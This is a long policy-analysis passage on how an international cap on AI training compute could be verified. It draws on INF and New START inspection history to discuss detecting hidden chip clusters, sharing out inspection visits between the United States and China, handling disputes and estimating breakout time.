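Unlike a hidden missile, a hidden cluster can become more capable over time, because better algorithms can more than make up for aging chips. Suppose 5% of the cluster's chips fail each year, while the computation needed for a given level of capability halves each year. After three years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 8,600 left, but they could do work that would have required about 69,000 chips at the start.

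### The smallest cluster a satellite can find

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an agreement has to bring under control every collection of chips big enough to violate it. They divide this into three problems:

- **Preventing escape from the control regime:** stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules.
- **Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition:** making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites.
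- **Detecting hidden capacity:** finding existing chips outside those sites.

As the cluster needed for a violation shrinks, they expect detecting hidden capacity to become unmanageable first, because a smaller cluster gives off fewer signs of its existence. They expect tracking known chips and new chips to remain manageable for longer. Inspectors can monitor known chips individually and, as a last resort, have them switched off, while new chips come from a handful of factories.

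Satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilization, a site with 10,000 H100s performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^18 FLOP per second. The table shows how long this cluster and others would take to reach three of the proposed caps.

| H100s | Power | Visible from outside | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
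|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 8 years | Centuries |

A state could break a cap of 10^25 FLOP in a month with a site that satellites can barely detect. It could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month with a site that looks like a hospital's plant room. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is much harder to break secretly, because a single site would need about 500,000 H100s and 500 megawatts to break it in 58 days.

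Cooling explains most of the difference. A 10-megawatt cluster fits in about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling equipment that usually serves much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A one-megawatt cluster can use air-cooled chillers, which are common on supermarkets and offices.

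The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin and comes from a single open project, software by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but nobody had deliberately hidden the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

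Other detection methods are of limited use. Electricity records could reveal a large load that never varies, but the other country's utilities would have to share them, and a state could generate its own power. Inspectors would also have to rule out many innocent data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Seismic sensors might pick up the fans and compressors of an underground site, but only if placed nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

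### Counting the missing chips

The parties could also estimate how many chips are hidden by subtracting the number declared from the number ever made. Public data provide a rough starting point. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, has located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million. It looked only for large sites, so governments could surely locate more.

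The owners of AI chips are easier to identify than the buildings that house them. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million untraced.

A million chips is 5% of the total. To rule out a hidden cluster that could reach 10^25 FLOP in 58 days, the parties would have to account for all but 5,000 H100-class chips, an error of 0.025%. For 10^27 FLOP, they could tolerate an error of 2.5%. The public count is not accurate enough for either, but satellites would have a good chance of finding a cluster large enough to break the higher cap. At the lower cap, neither chip counts nor satellites are likely to find the cluster.

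Smuggling makes the count less reliable. Sales records usually name a buyer, who may have passed the chips on, so some of the 15.7 million traced chips may no longer be with their recorded owners. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, replicas took the place of servers that had already left.

An amnesty could bring some of these chips onto the lists. For the first few months, each side could declare chips without explaining how it had obtained them. Washington would dislike forgiving smugglers, but inspectors could then monitor the chips. Records of other equipment could help inspectors find the rest, since a hidden cluster also needs servers, network switches, transformers and chillers.

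If the parties also monitored chip factories and registered every new chip, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement, so the first count of those chips would be especially important. A 1% error in a count of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000 chips, enough for 40 clusters that could each exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP in 58 days.

### Chips in other countries

A state could also keep its undeclared chips abroad. If a Chinese company rented a cluster in Malaysia, a purely bilateral agreement would give American inspectors no right to enter the building. Chinese inspectors would likewise have no right to enter an American company's cluster in the Gulf.

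The missile treaties also had to deal with allies. START I barred the parties from transferring the weapons it covered to other states, except under existing American cooperation with Britain. INF inspectors could visit declared bases in the European countries that hosted the two sides' missiles. Neither rule would have led inspectors to the SS-23s in East Germany, which neither side had listed.

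Each party could declare every large AI cluster that its companies own or rent abroad and get the host country's consent to inspections before using it. Enforcement would be harder than it was for missiles, because a company can rent chips through a foreign subsidiary without moving any hardware. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

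### Whistleblowers

People can reveal a site that sensors miss. Baker and colleagues would use whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence both to look for hidden data centers and to check declared ones. The chance that someone reports a hidden site depends heavily on how many people know about it.

If each person who knows about a hidden cluster independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87% when 200 people know, but under 10% when ten do. Building a large site involves hundreds of workers and suppliers, while a few technicians could install a container of servers. The 1% figure is a guess, and the real one would probably be lower in a state that punished such reports as treason. The agreement could require each government to protect people who report violations to a joint body, but a government that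 was hiding a cluster would be unlikely to keep that promise.

### Challenge inspections and how rarely states use them

Satellite images and tips usually provide grounds for suspicion rather than proof. An unusual cooling plant, for example, might serve a secret cluster or a cold-storage warehouse. A challenge inspection would let inspectors enter an undeclared site to find out.

The IAEA's experience is the best argument for a right to inspect suspected undeclared sites. Baker recounts that the agency's inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments then strengthened the system. The agency now takes tips from national intelligence services, and it can investigate suspect sites much more easily in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol.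 Baker knows of no major failure of this stronger system.

The agency also had an older right to "special inspections". According to *Inspections of undeclared activities and facilities*, some states believed it covered undeclared sites, while others held that a state could refuse. The IAEA is known to have invoked the right in only two countries, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members the clearest right to inspect undeclared sites. Any member can request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the inspectors can stay for up to 84 hours. No member is known to have requested one. The United States has accused other members of violations without requesting an inspection, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would also allow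 inspections of suspicious sites, but it has never entered into force.

Governments have good reasons not to request inspections. A request is a public accusation and may reveal how the accuser got its information. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, and the other side may retaliate with a request of its own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not use this right against a violator backed by a great power. They propose that anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This could work for power grids and cloud services that already report data, but it would not expose a cluster with its own generator, because monitors would receive no data about it.

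### How far a challenge right should reach

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections. These inspections would be most useful if the agreement also required all AI chips to be kept in monitored facilities, as Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors would then only have to determine whether a building held a cluster, not what its chips had computed.

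The notice period would also do less harm at an undeclared site than at a declared one, where an operator can delete a training run in minutes. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers, weighing some 160 tonnes in total. The trucks removing them might show up on satellite images, and the power lines and cooling plant would stay behind. A cluster of 100 H100s would fit in one truck, so its removal would be harder to detect.

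Inspectors would need good leads. If each side could make five challenges a year and one suspicion in five was correct, its annual chance of finding at least one hidden cluster would be 67%. If only one in 50 was correct, the chance would be about 10%.

The main objection to a right to inspect any site is that governments could use it to spy. A government could claim to suspect a hidden cluster at a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency, and some of those buildings do contain large computers. American officials came to fear such spying when they considered their own early INF proposal for inspections almost anywhere. The United States has remained cautious since. Under its Additional Protocol, IAEA inspectors can visit sites it has not declared only with its agreement, and American law requires an FBI agent to accompany each team of chemical weapons inspectors.

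To limit the intrusion, inspectors could first measure a building's electricity supply and heat output from outside, and enter only if the readings were consistent with a banned cluster. Once inside, escorts could cover other equipment or take the inspectors straight to the rooms with enough power for such a cluster. A small annual quota would also discourage speculative inspection requests.

How much spying the right would permit depends largely on the cap. The parties could apply the same power rule to whole buildings that they use for rooms at declared sites. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, that would limit challenges to the few places with the 400 megawatts or so needed to exceed the cap in 58 days, plus groups of smaller sites that might be training together. At 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would fall to four megawatts, which would include many factories and military bases. At 10^24 FLOP, it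 would fall to 400 kilowatts, and inspectors could plausibly ask to enter almost any large building.

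## Equal rights between unequal parties

Equal inspection rights would expose the United States more than China, because the United States has more data centers. The INF Treaty had a similar imbalance, except that the Soviet Union was the larger party. The United States entered the talks insisting on equal limits and rights, according to the State Department, and the treaty gave the two sides nearly identical rights. But in 1987 the Soviet Union declared 1,752 missiles and the United States 859, and inspectors had 130 Soviet sites to check against 31 American ones.

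Under the INF Treaty's quota of 20 short-notice visits each, the United States could visit 15% of the original Soviet sites in a year, while the Soviet Union could visit 65% of the American ones. Baseline, closeout and elimination inspections, which did not count toward the quota, made up for this because the side with more sites and missiles received more of them. This largely explains why the United States carried out 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successors 540.

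### Why the Soviet Union got Magna

Portal monitoring was harder to make equal, because only the Soviet Union had a plant that still assembled missiles resembling the banned ones. If the treaty had covered only plants of that kind, Americans would have lived at Votkinsk for 13 years while no Soviet inspectors lived in the United States.

The negotiators therefore added a clause to Article XI, which covers inspections. It required a state without such a plant to open "an agreed former missile production facility" instead, and the treaty named Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna.

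Soviet inspectors had little to find at the Hercules plant in Utah, because the company no longer made Pershing II motors. Moscow mostly gained equal status, along with a way to respond in Utah to whatever the Americans did at Votkinsk.

An AI agreement could need a similar clause. Suppose it allowed resident inspectors only at clusters above a certain size, and only the United States had any that large. China could then open its largest site, whatever its size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If each side stationed a team at the other's site, the Chinese team would watch about 14 times as much computing capacity as the American team.

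### Reciprocity as a restraint

Harahan writes that because the two sides had the same rights, whatever happened at either Votkinsk or Magna influenced what happened at the other. This influence began before the treaty was in force. American officials visited Votkinsk on 4 and 5 February 1988 to discuss what their inspectors would need. Less than two weeks later, the head of the Votkinsk production association was in Utah, discussing site preparations and medical care for the Soviet team. The two teams also moved into their permanent housing at about the same time, the Americans in early April 1989 and the Soviets on 18 April.

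Each side had to expect the other to copy its demands. If the Americans had asked for more patrols or a closer look at the cargo, the Soviet team could have asked for the same at Magna. Demanding a measure makes sense only if a state expects to learn more from it than it would reveal under the same measure at home. American officials had already reached this conclusion about their early proposal to inspect almost any missile-related site.

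Reciprocity does less to restrain a side that has little to lose from a measure. The United States insisted on X-raying missiles at Votkinsk, and it probably had little reason to fear a matching demand because the Soviet Union had chosen not to install an imaging system at Magna.

Equal inspection rights could also be worth less to China than to the United States when it comes to AI chips. American inspectors might want to examine Huawei's chips closely. China could demand the same access to Nvidia's, but Chinese companies have been buying and studying those for years, so Beijing would do better to negotiate a specific ban on such examinations than to rely on the threat of retaliation. But if American companies are ahead in training methods, Washington has more to lose from inspections that reveal them, so it would have good reason to limit its own demands.

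### A private company's plant

The Soviet state owned the Votkinsk plant, but the Magna plant belonged to a private company, Hercules. Harahan calls the right to monitor a private industrial plant continuously "extraordinary". For nearly seven months, Congress, senior officials and the press wanted to know how the preparations were going. The inspection agency posted a small staff to Magna to work with Hercules managers. Harahan describes the start as difficult, but General Lajoie later praised the company for its cooperation.

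Article XI made each government, rather than the plant's owner, responsible for letting the other side set up its monitoring system. An AI agreement would need the same rule, or a government could blame a company for refusing to let inspectors in.

In the United States, inspections would mainly involve a few very large companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of tracked global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Hercules presumably wanted to stay on good terms with the government that bought its rocket motors. The five technology companies depend much less on government contracts, so Washington would probably need legislation to require access, within constitutional limits. China's large data centers belong partly to state-owned telecommunications companies, which Beijing can simply instruct, and partly to private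 companies such as Huawei and Alibaba. The same access right would therefore take more legal work in Washington than in Beijing.

### Bases in allied countries

INF inspections had to extend beyond the two parties' own territory, because all 429 of the intermediate-range missiles that the United States listed as deployed were in Western Europe, at eight bases in West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium. A ninth base, in the Netherlands, was listed but held no missiles. Article XI gave each side the right to inspect the other's bases in these "basing countries".

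Soviet teams flew directly to Frankfurt, Brussels, Rome, Amsterdam's Schiphol airport or the Greenham Common air base in England. The Americans were responsible for escorting them, even though the bases were in other countries. American teams entered East Germany through Leipzig and Czechoslovakia through Prague.

Under the INF Treaty, neither side could use more than half of its annual inspection quota in any one basing country. During the first three years, this meant at most ten Soviet visits a year to West Germany. The rule spared any one ally from hosting most of the inspections, but a similar rule for data centers could let American companies reduce their chance of inspection by building where sites are already concentrated. If the United States had 40 sites, 30 of them in one Gulf state, and China had 18 visits a year, China could use only nine visits in that state, covering 30% of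 the sites there. The other nine could cover 90% of the ten remaining sites. The limit should therefore rise with the host's share of the sites.

The treaty did not cover weapons that the allies owned. The United States refused to include British and French missiles, or West Germany's 72 Pershing IAs. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the German case by announcing in August 1987 that West Germany would dismantle its missiles if the two powers scrapped theirs. His promise never became part of the treaty. A host country that owns a large cluster might make a similar promise, but inspectors would have no right to check it unless the country also agreed to let them in.

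Finding willing hosts could be harder than in 1987, when each host was allied with the power whose missiles it held. The Carnegie Endowment describes Gulf states competing to attract AI developers by offering energy and money. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists Australia, Japan and Malaysia among the countries where developers plan data centers of several hundred megawatts. Malaysia is not a formal ally of either power, and it might want its own officials present, or some benefit in return, before letting Chinese and American inspectors search buildings on its territory.

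### How unequal the two sides are

MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of estimates by Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the US share of the world's frontier AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%. Europe 2031 puts China's current share, measured by power, at around 11% and assumes it will reach 15% by 2031. The 11% figure also comes from Epoch AI, so the two estimates are not independent. They suggest that the United States has roughly five to seven times as much capacity as China.

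The number of sites is less certain, because it depends on what counts as one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, most of which presumably do ordinary computing. In September 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 86 AI data centers worldwide and estimated that they held 44% of all AI computing capacity. A country could have a few dozen declared sites or several hundred, depending on the minimum size set in the agreement.

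The two countries also use different chips. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity and that Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, while Huawei has a small but growing share. Counting chips without adjusting for their speed would treat slow and fast chips as equal.

INF's negotiators solved a similar problem by counting warheads. Before the final ban took effect, each side had to cut its intermediate-range missiles until they carried no more than 200 warheads in total. That allowed 200 American missiles with one warhead each, but only 66 Soviet SS-20s with three each. For AI chips, the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's performance as a multiple of Nvidia's H100. But that multiple depends on the task, because a chip with fast arithmetic may have slow memory. Each side would therefore have a reason to argue for the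 conversion that made its own sites look smaller.

### Three rules for sharing out visits

Suppose the United States declares 40 sites and China declares 15. The site sizes in the table are invented, but their totals keep MUFG's ratio of five to one, with 5 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 1 million for China.

| Size of site | American sites | Chinese sites |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 with 500,000 H100-equivalents each | 2 with 200,000 each |
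| Medium | 10 with 150,000 each | 5 with 80,000 each |
| Small | 25 with 40,000 each | 8 with 25,000 each |

The simplest rule gives each side 18 visits a year, as New START did. A second rule keeps the total at 36 but divides the visits in proportion to each side's number of sites. A third requires each side to open sites that hold the same share of its computing capacity, here 80%. In the next table, a site counts as covered if it receives at least one visit a year, and inspectors visit the largest sites first.

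| Rule | Visits to American sites | Visits to Chinese sites | American coverage | Chinese coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal visits | 18 | 18 | 45% of sites, 82% of capacity | All |
| Visits in proportion to sites | 26 | 10 | 65% of sites, 89% of capacity | 67% of sites, 88% of capacity |
| Equal share of capacity | 15 | 7 | 38% of sites, 80% of capacity | 47% of sites, 80% of capacity |

Giving each country the same number of visits favors the United States. Its inspectors could visit every Chinese site and have three visits left over, while China's could reach fewer than half of the American sites. If China always started with the largest sites, the difference would look smaller when measured by capacity, because the sites it missed would all be small. But each small American site would then have only a 12% chance of a visit in a given year.

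Dividing visits in proportion to sites would remove most of this advantage. China would prefer it, but the United States would have to host 26 visits and make only ten. American critics would probably call that unequal, even though both sides' coverage would be nearly the same.

Inspecting an equal share of each side's capacity again favors the larger party. If inspectors cover 80% on each side, they miss a million H100-equivalents in the United States and 200,000 in China. Working together at 40% utilization, the unchecked American chips would reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, and the unchecked Chinese chips would take 145. China might therefore ask for equal amounts of unchecked capacity. To leave only 200,000 H100-equivalents unchecked on each side, the United States would have to open 35 of its 40 sites and China seven of its 15.

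The best rule depends partly on the cap. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could concentrate on the large and medium sites and on the links between the small ones, because none of the small sites could reach the cap on its own in less than about two years. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a small American site could violate it in about a week and a small Chinese one in 12 days, so the number of sites would matter more than their capacity.

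The parties could also combine two kinds of visit, as INF did. The agreement might require one visit a year to every site with more than 50,000 H100-equivalents and give each side ten more visits to use anywhere. Both governments would have identical rights, but American sites would receive 25 visits and Chinese sites 17. Coverage of the smaller sites would still be unequal, because ten visits would cover all eight in China but only 40% of those in the United States. That inequality seems tolerable only under a high cap.

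### Splitting and merging sites

Each rule would give the parties a reason to redraw the boundaries of their sites. Under equal visits, a state benefits from having more sites. If the United States divided each of its five large sites into four, it would have 55 sites, and China's 18 visits would cover 33% of them instead of 45%. Declaring ten empty halls as sites instead would reduce coverage to 36%.

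If visits are allocated in proportion to sites, a country can gain by merging its sites on paper. Suppose the United States turned 25 small sites into five by drawing one boundary around each group of five. Its total would fall from 40 sites to 20, and it would receive 21 visits instead of 26, while its own visits to China would rise from ten to 15. A Chinese team inspecting a merged site would also have to check five former sites in the time allowed for one.

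A rule based on capacity is harder to exploit by redrawing site boundaries, since the number of chips stays the same. Splitting the five large American sites would still double the number of visits needed to cover 80% of capacity, from 15 to 30. A state could also keep old chips in its largest halls and put new ones in small sites. If the conversion to H100-equivalents overstated the old chips' capacity, inspectors could reach 80% without seeing the best chips.

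Article VIII of INF prevented such tricks by barring each side from adding bases or support facilities to the list or changing their location or boundaries, except for the places where it destroyed missiles. This ban suited a treaty that was closing every site, but not an industry that builds new data centers every year.

The parties would need a definition of a site that did not depend on where the owner put the fence. They could count buildings as one site if they had the same operator, stood within a few kilometers of each other and had fast links between them. The distance limit is necessary because fast links may connect a company's data centers across a whole country. The parties could recalculate the number of visits after each six-monthly data exchange, so that a state gained little by redrawing its sites just before signing.

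### Whose inspectors

Each party to the INF Treaty and New START used only its own inspectors, which is normal for agreements between two states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time. These percentages appear to be shares of the 99 compliance mechanisms in their database, rather than of its 33 treaties. They show what states agreed to, which is not necessarily what worked best.

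The number of parties explains much of the difference. If every state inspected every other, two states would need two inspection programs and ten would need 90. The Chemical Weapons Convention, with 193 members, would need more than 37,000.

With only two parties, there is a strong case for each using its own inspectors rather than an international agency's. Neither government has to trust someone else's report, and each can send people who know its intelligence on the other side. Reciprocity also works better, because a state that resents the other's demands can make the same demands in return. It could not do this to an international agency, which has no data centers of its own.

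An agency would have other advantages. A government would find it harder to dismiss an agency's findings as political, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out. Institutions also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other, and data centers would need a lot of it. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that companies might be more willing to submit confidential hardware inventories to a central body, but rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no such body exists.

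It would also be hard to create an agency that both governments considered neutral. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) imagines an agency growing out of cooperation between American allies' AI safety institutes. It would monitor national AI rules, and states without approved rules would lose access to advanced chips. That threat means less to China, which already faces export controls and makes some of its own chips. Beijing would also hardly see such an agency as impartial.

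*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA divides power among its members. It reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot impose penalties. The United States and China can both veto Security Council action, so an AI agency with the same powers could do little more than publish its findings about either country.

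Any inspectorate would have trouble finding qualified staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The United States could hire contractors, as it did at Votkinsk, but the people best qualified to inspect a Chinese company's cluster may well work for its American competitors.

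Scher and colleagues' draft creates an international agency but also lets the United States and China each verify compliance independently, with access to declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. This would reassure governments that do not trust the agency. It would also remove much of the confidentiality that might persuade companies to cooperate, because the rival government would see their inventories.

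The parties' own inspectors are the more practical choice for data centers in the United States and China, at least at first, because the two governments could start without designing a new institution. An international agency would be more useful in third countries. Malaysia or a Gulf state might accept international officials more readily than inspectors from two rival powers, and the agency could inspect both sides' clusters there under the same rules.

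## Refused inspections, disputes and the end of the treaties

Inspectors can enter a site only if the state that controls it lets them in, no matter who employs them. INF and New START each had a commission for disputes, but neither could overrule a government that refused entry. Both treaties ended after disputes that their commissions failed to settle.

### The two commissions

The INF Treaty set up the Special Verification Commission, and New START set up the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Both consisted of government delegations, with no judges or neutral members. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sat on the INF commission alongside Russia and the United States.

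The INF commission met when a party requested it. New START required at least two commission sessions a year unless both sides agreed to fewer. According to NTI, the New START sessions usually took place in Geneva, and the two in 2017 lasted two weeks each.

A complaint could come from an intelligence agency or from inspectors who had photographed something their escorts could not explain. Their government then raised it through diplomats or at the commission, where the other side could offer an explanation or agree to change a procedure. If the delegations disagreed, the complaint went back to the two governments, and the one that had complained could drop it, retaliate or leave the treaty.

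This worked for technical problems when both governments wanted the treaty to last, as they did during the 1990 dispute over X-rays at Votkinsk. But it also gave a government that had lost interest an easy way to stop cooperating. Under New START, for example, the commission had to agree each year on the number of missile tests for which the two sides would exchange flight data. When Russia stopped attending, the commission could not agree on a number, and the exchange ended. An AI agreement could avoid this by keeping last year's arrangements in force until the parties agree on new ones.

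### The missile that ended INF

INF inspections ended on schedule in May 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, US intelligence believes that Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s.

Daniel Coats, then director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometers, which INF allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometers. Each test looked legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range.

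The United States noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. It did not publish its evidence at the time, and it did not name the missile until late 2017. By then, Russia had finished testing the missile and had apparently begun deploying it in December 2016.

The commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling the dispute. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then admitted it did but said its range was under 500 kilometers. Russia also made complaints of its own, including that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles.

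In January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display its 9M729 missile and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania were harmless. Washington refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Andrea Thompson, the American official in charge of arms control, said an inspection could not "confirm the distance that missile can travel." Both sides suspended the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, and the American withdrawal took effect six months later.

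### Would inspectors have found it?

Longer inspection rights would probably not have exposed the 9M729 missile. INF inspectors could visit only listed sites, and the permanent team watched a single factory. One of the first two 9M729 units reportedly stayed at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the other moved to a different base. The Soviet Union had listed Kapustin Yar as a missile destruction site, so longer inspection rights might have given inspectors some access there, but not necessarily to the right part of the large test range.

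Even if inspectors had found the 9M729, they could not have proved the violation by measuring it, because it closely resembled a permitted missile, the 9M728. Russia admitted that the 9M729 was slightly longer but said the extra space held a larger warhead and guidance system. The key evidence came from flight tests, which the United States had detected without inspectors.

Inspections could still have made the missile harder to deploy, because Russia would have had to keep it away from every listed base. They would also have given American officials regular chances to ask about it. But INF gave inspectors no right to visit unlisted sites and no way to measure range, and extending the same inspections for more years would not have changed that. An agreement that capped training runs but only let inspectors count chips would have a similar gap.

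### How New START ended

New START broke down in stages. The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. On 8 August 2022, as they prepared to resume, Russia said it would not admit American inspectors. According to NTI, Russia blamed travel restrictions that the United States had imposed after the invasion of Ukraine, which it said kept Russian inspectors from reaching American bases and gave Washington a one-sided advantage.

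The commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo from 29 November, but Russia called off the meeting the day before. The Arms Control Association reports that Moscow first said the meeting was postponed, then refused to set a new date because of American statements and actions over Ukraine. On 31 January 2023, the United States announced that Russia was violating the treaty.

President Vladimir Putin announced Russia's suspension of New START on 21 February 2023. He said Russia would not resume full participation unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia promised to keep to the limits on warheads and missiles and to continue giving notice of missile tests.

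According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), Russia formally notified the United States of the suspension on 28 February and stopped sending treaty notifications that day. In March, it rejected an American request for an emergency meeting of the commission. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but responded by withholding its own six-monthly data from March and its notifications from June.

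The treaty's limits therefore remained in force after nearly all the means of checking them had ended, until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had proposed that both sides voluntarily observe the limits for another year, but Washington never formally replied, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026). The ministry considered both sides free of any obligation under the treaty.

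Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump called New START "badly negotiated" and asked for a modernized replacement. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno (2026) said in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that the treaty could not legally be extended again. He said extending it would have been a mistake anyway, because it left out China's growing arsenal, Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and some of Russia's new long-range ones.

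On 11 February, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Axios had reported talks on a six-month informal arrangement. Asked about an informal deal, an American official replied, "I know of no such agreement" (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

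Six months after New START expired, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Washington was still refusing talks under current conditions. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

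### Why a refusal is hard to interpret

A state may keep inspectors out because it is hiding a violation, but Russia also had reasons unrelated to its warheads. It was fighting a war against a country armed by the United States, and it wanted something in return for inspections.

The strength of a refusal as evidence depends on how often an honest state would also refuse. If p is the chance of cheating before the refusal, a is the chance that a cheater refuses, and b is the chance that an honest state refuses, the chance of cheating after a refusal is:

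**p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]**

Suppose p is 10% and a is 90%. In calm times, when an honest state would refuse 5% of the time, a refusal raises the probability that the state is cheating to 67%. In a crisis, when an honest state might refuse 60% of the time, a refusal raises it only to 14%. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of cheating in a crisis, when refusals are also more likely.

Nearly two years after the suspension, the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024. It thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year, but it could not tell. It added that inspections and data would have reduced this uncertainty without removing it.

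An American official made a similar claim, that the United States saw no evidence of noncompliance. Dodge (2025) argues in *Next Steps in Arms Control?* that this was misleading if the United States could not monitor compliance. She is right about small violations, which would leave few signs. Her objection is weaker against the department's claim about large violations, because American satellites could still watch Russian bases.

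If China or the United States stopped inspections of its data centers, the other country could still tell from satellite images that a large site was running, but not whether it was training a banned model. The other country therefore could not rule out even a very large violation.

The parties could make refusals easier to interpret by removing innocent reasons for them. Standing visas and guaranteed flights would have addressed Russia's complaint about travel. Inspectors who lived near the largest sites could keep working through a pandemic. A state could still invent an excuse to refuse, but it would have fewer available.

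### How much time a violator gains

Breakout time is how long a state needs to obtain what a limit was meant to prevent, once it decides to break that limit. Breakout with a new missile takes years. Russia needed roughly a decade to develop and deploy the 9M729. The United States left INF in August 2019, and six and a half years later DiNanno described new US missiles in the banned range as only near deployment.

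Adding warheads to existing missiles is faster. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2025) notes that both countries have spare warheads they could add. New START therefore also limited launchers and bombers, including those not in use. The Arms Control Association explains that this kept either side from holding a large reserve for a sudden expansion.

A cap on training runs would leave such a reserve in place, because the chips used for legal work could also perform an illegal run. The illustrative cluster performs 8.6×10^24 FLOP a day, so it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. The table shows what it could do during some of the delays in the missile treaties.

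| Delay | Length | FLOP the cluster could perform |
|---|---|---|
| New START's notice period for withdrawal | 3 months | 7.9×10^26 |
| From Russia's refusal of inspections to the American finding of a violation | 176 days | 1.5×10^27 |
| INF's notice period for withdrawal | 6 months | 1.6×10^27 |
| Between the INF commission's meetings in 2016 and 2017 | 13 months | 3.4×10^27 |
| From the public accusation over the 9M729 to the end of INF | 5 years | 1.6×10^28 |

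Every delay except the first would give a single cluster enough time to exceed even a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Several clusters working together could exceed it during the first delay too.
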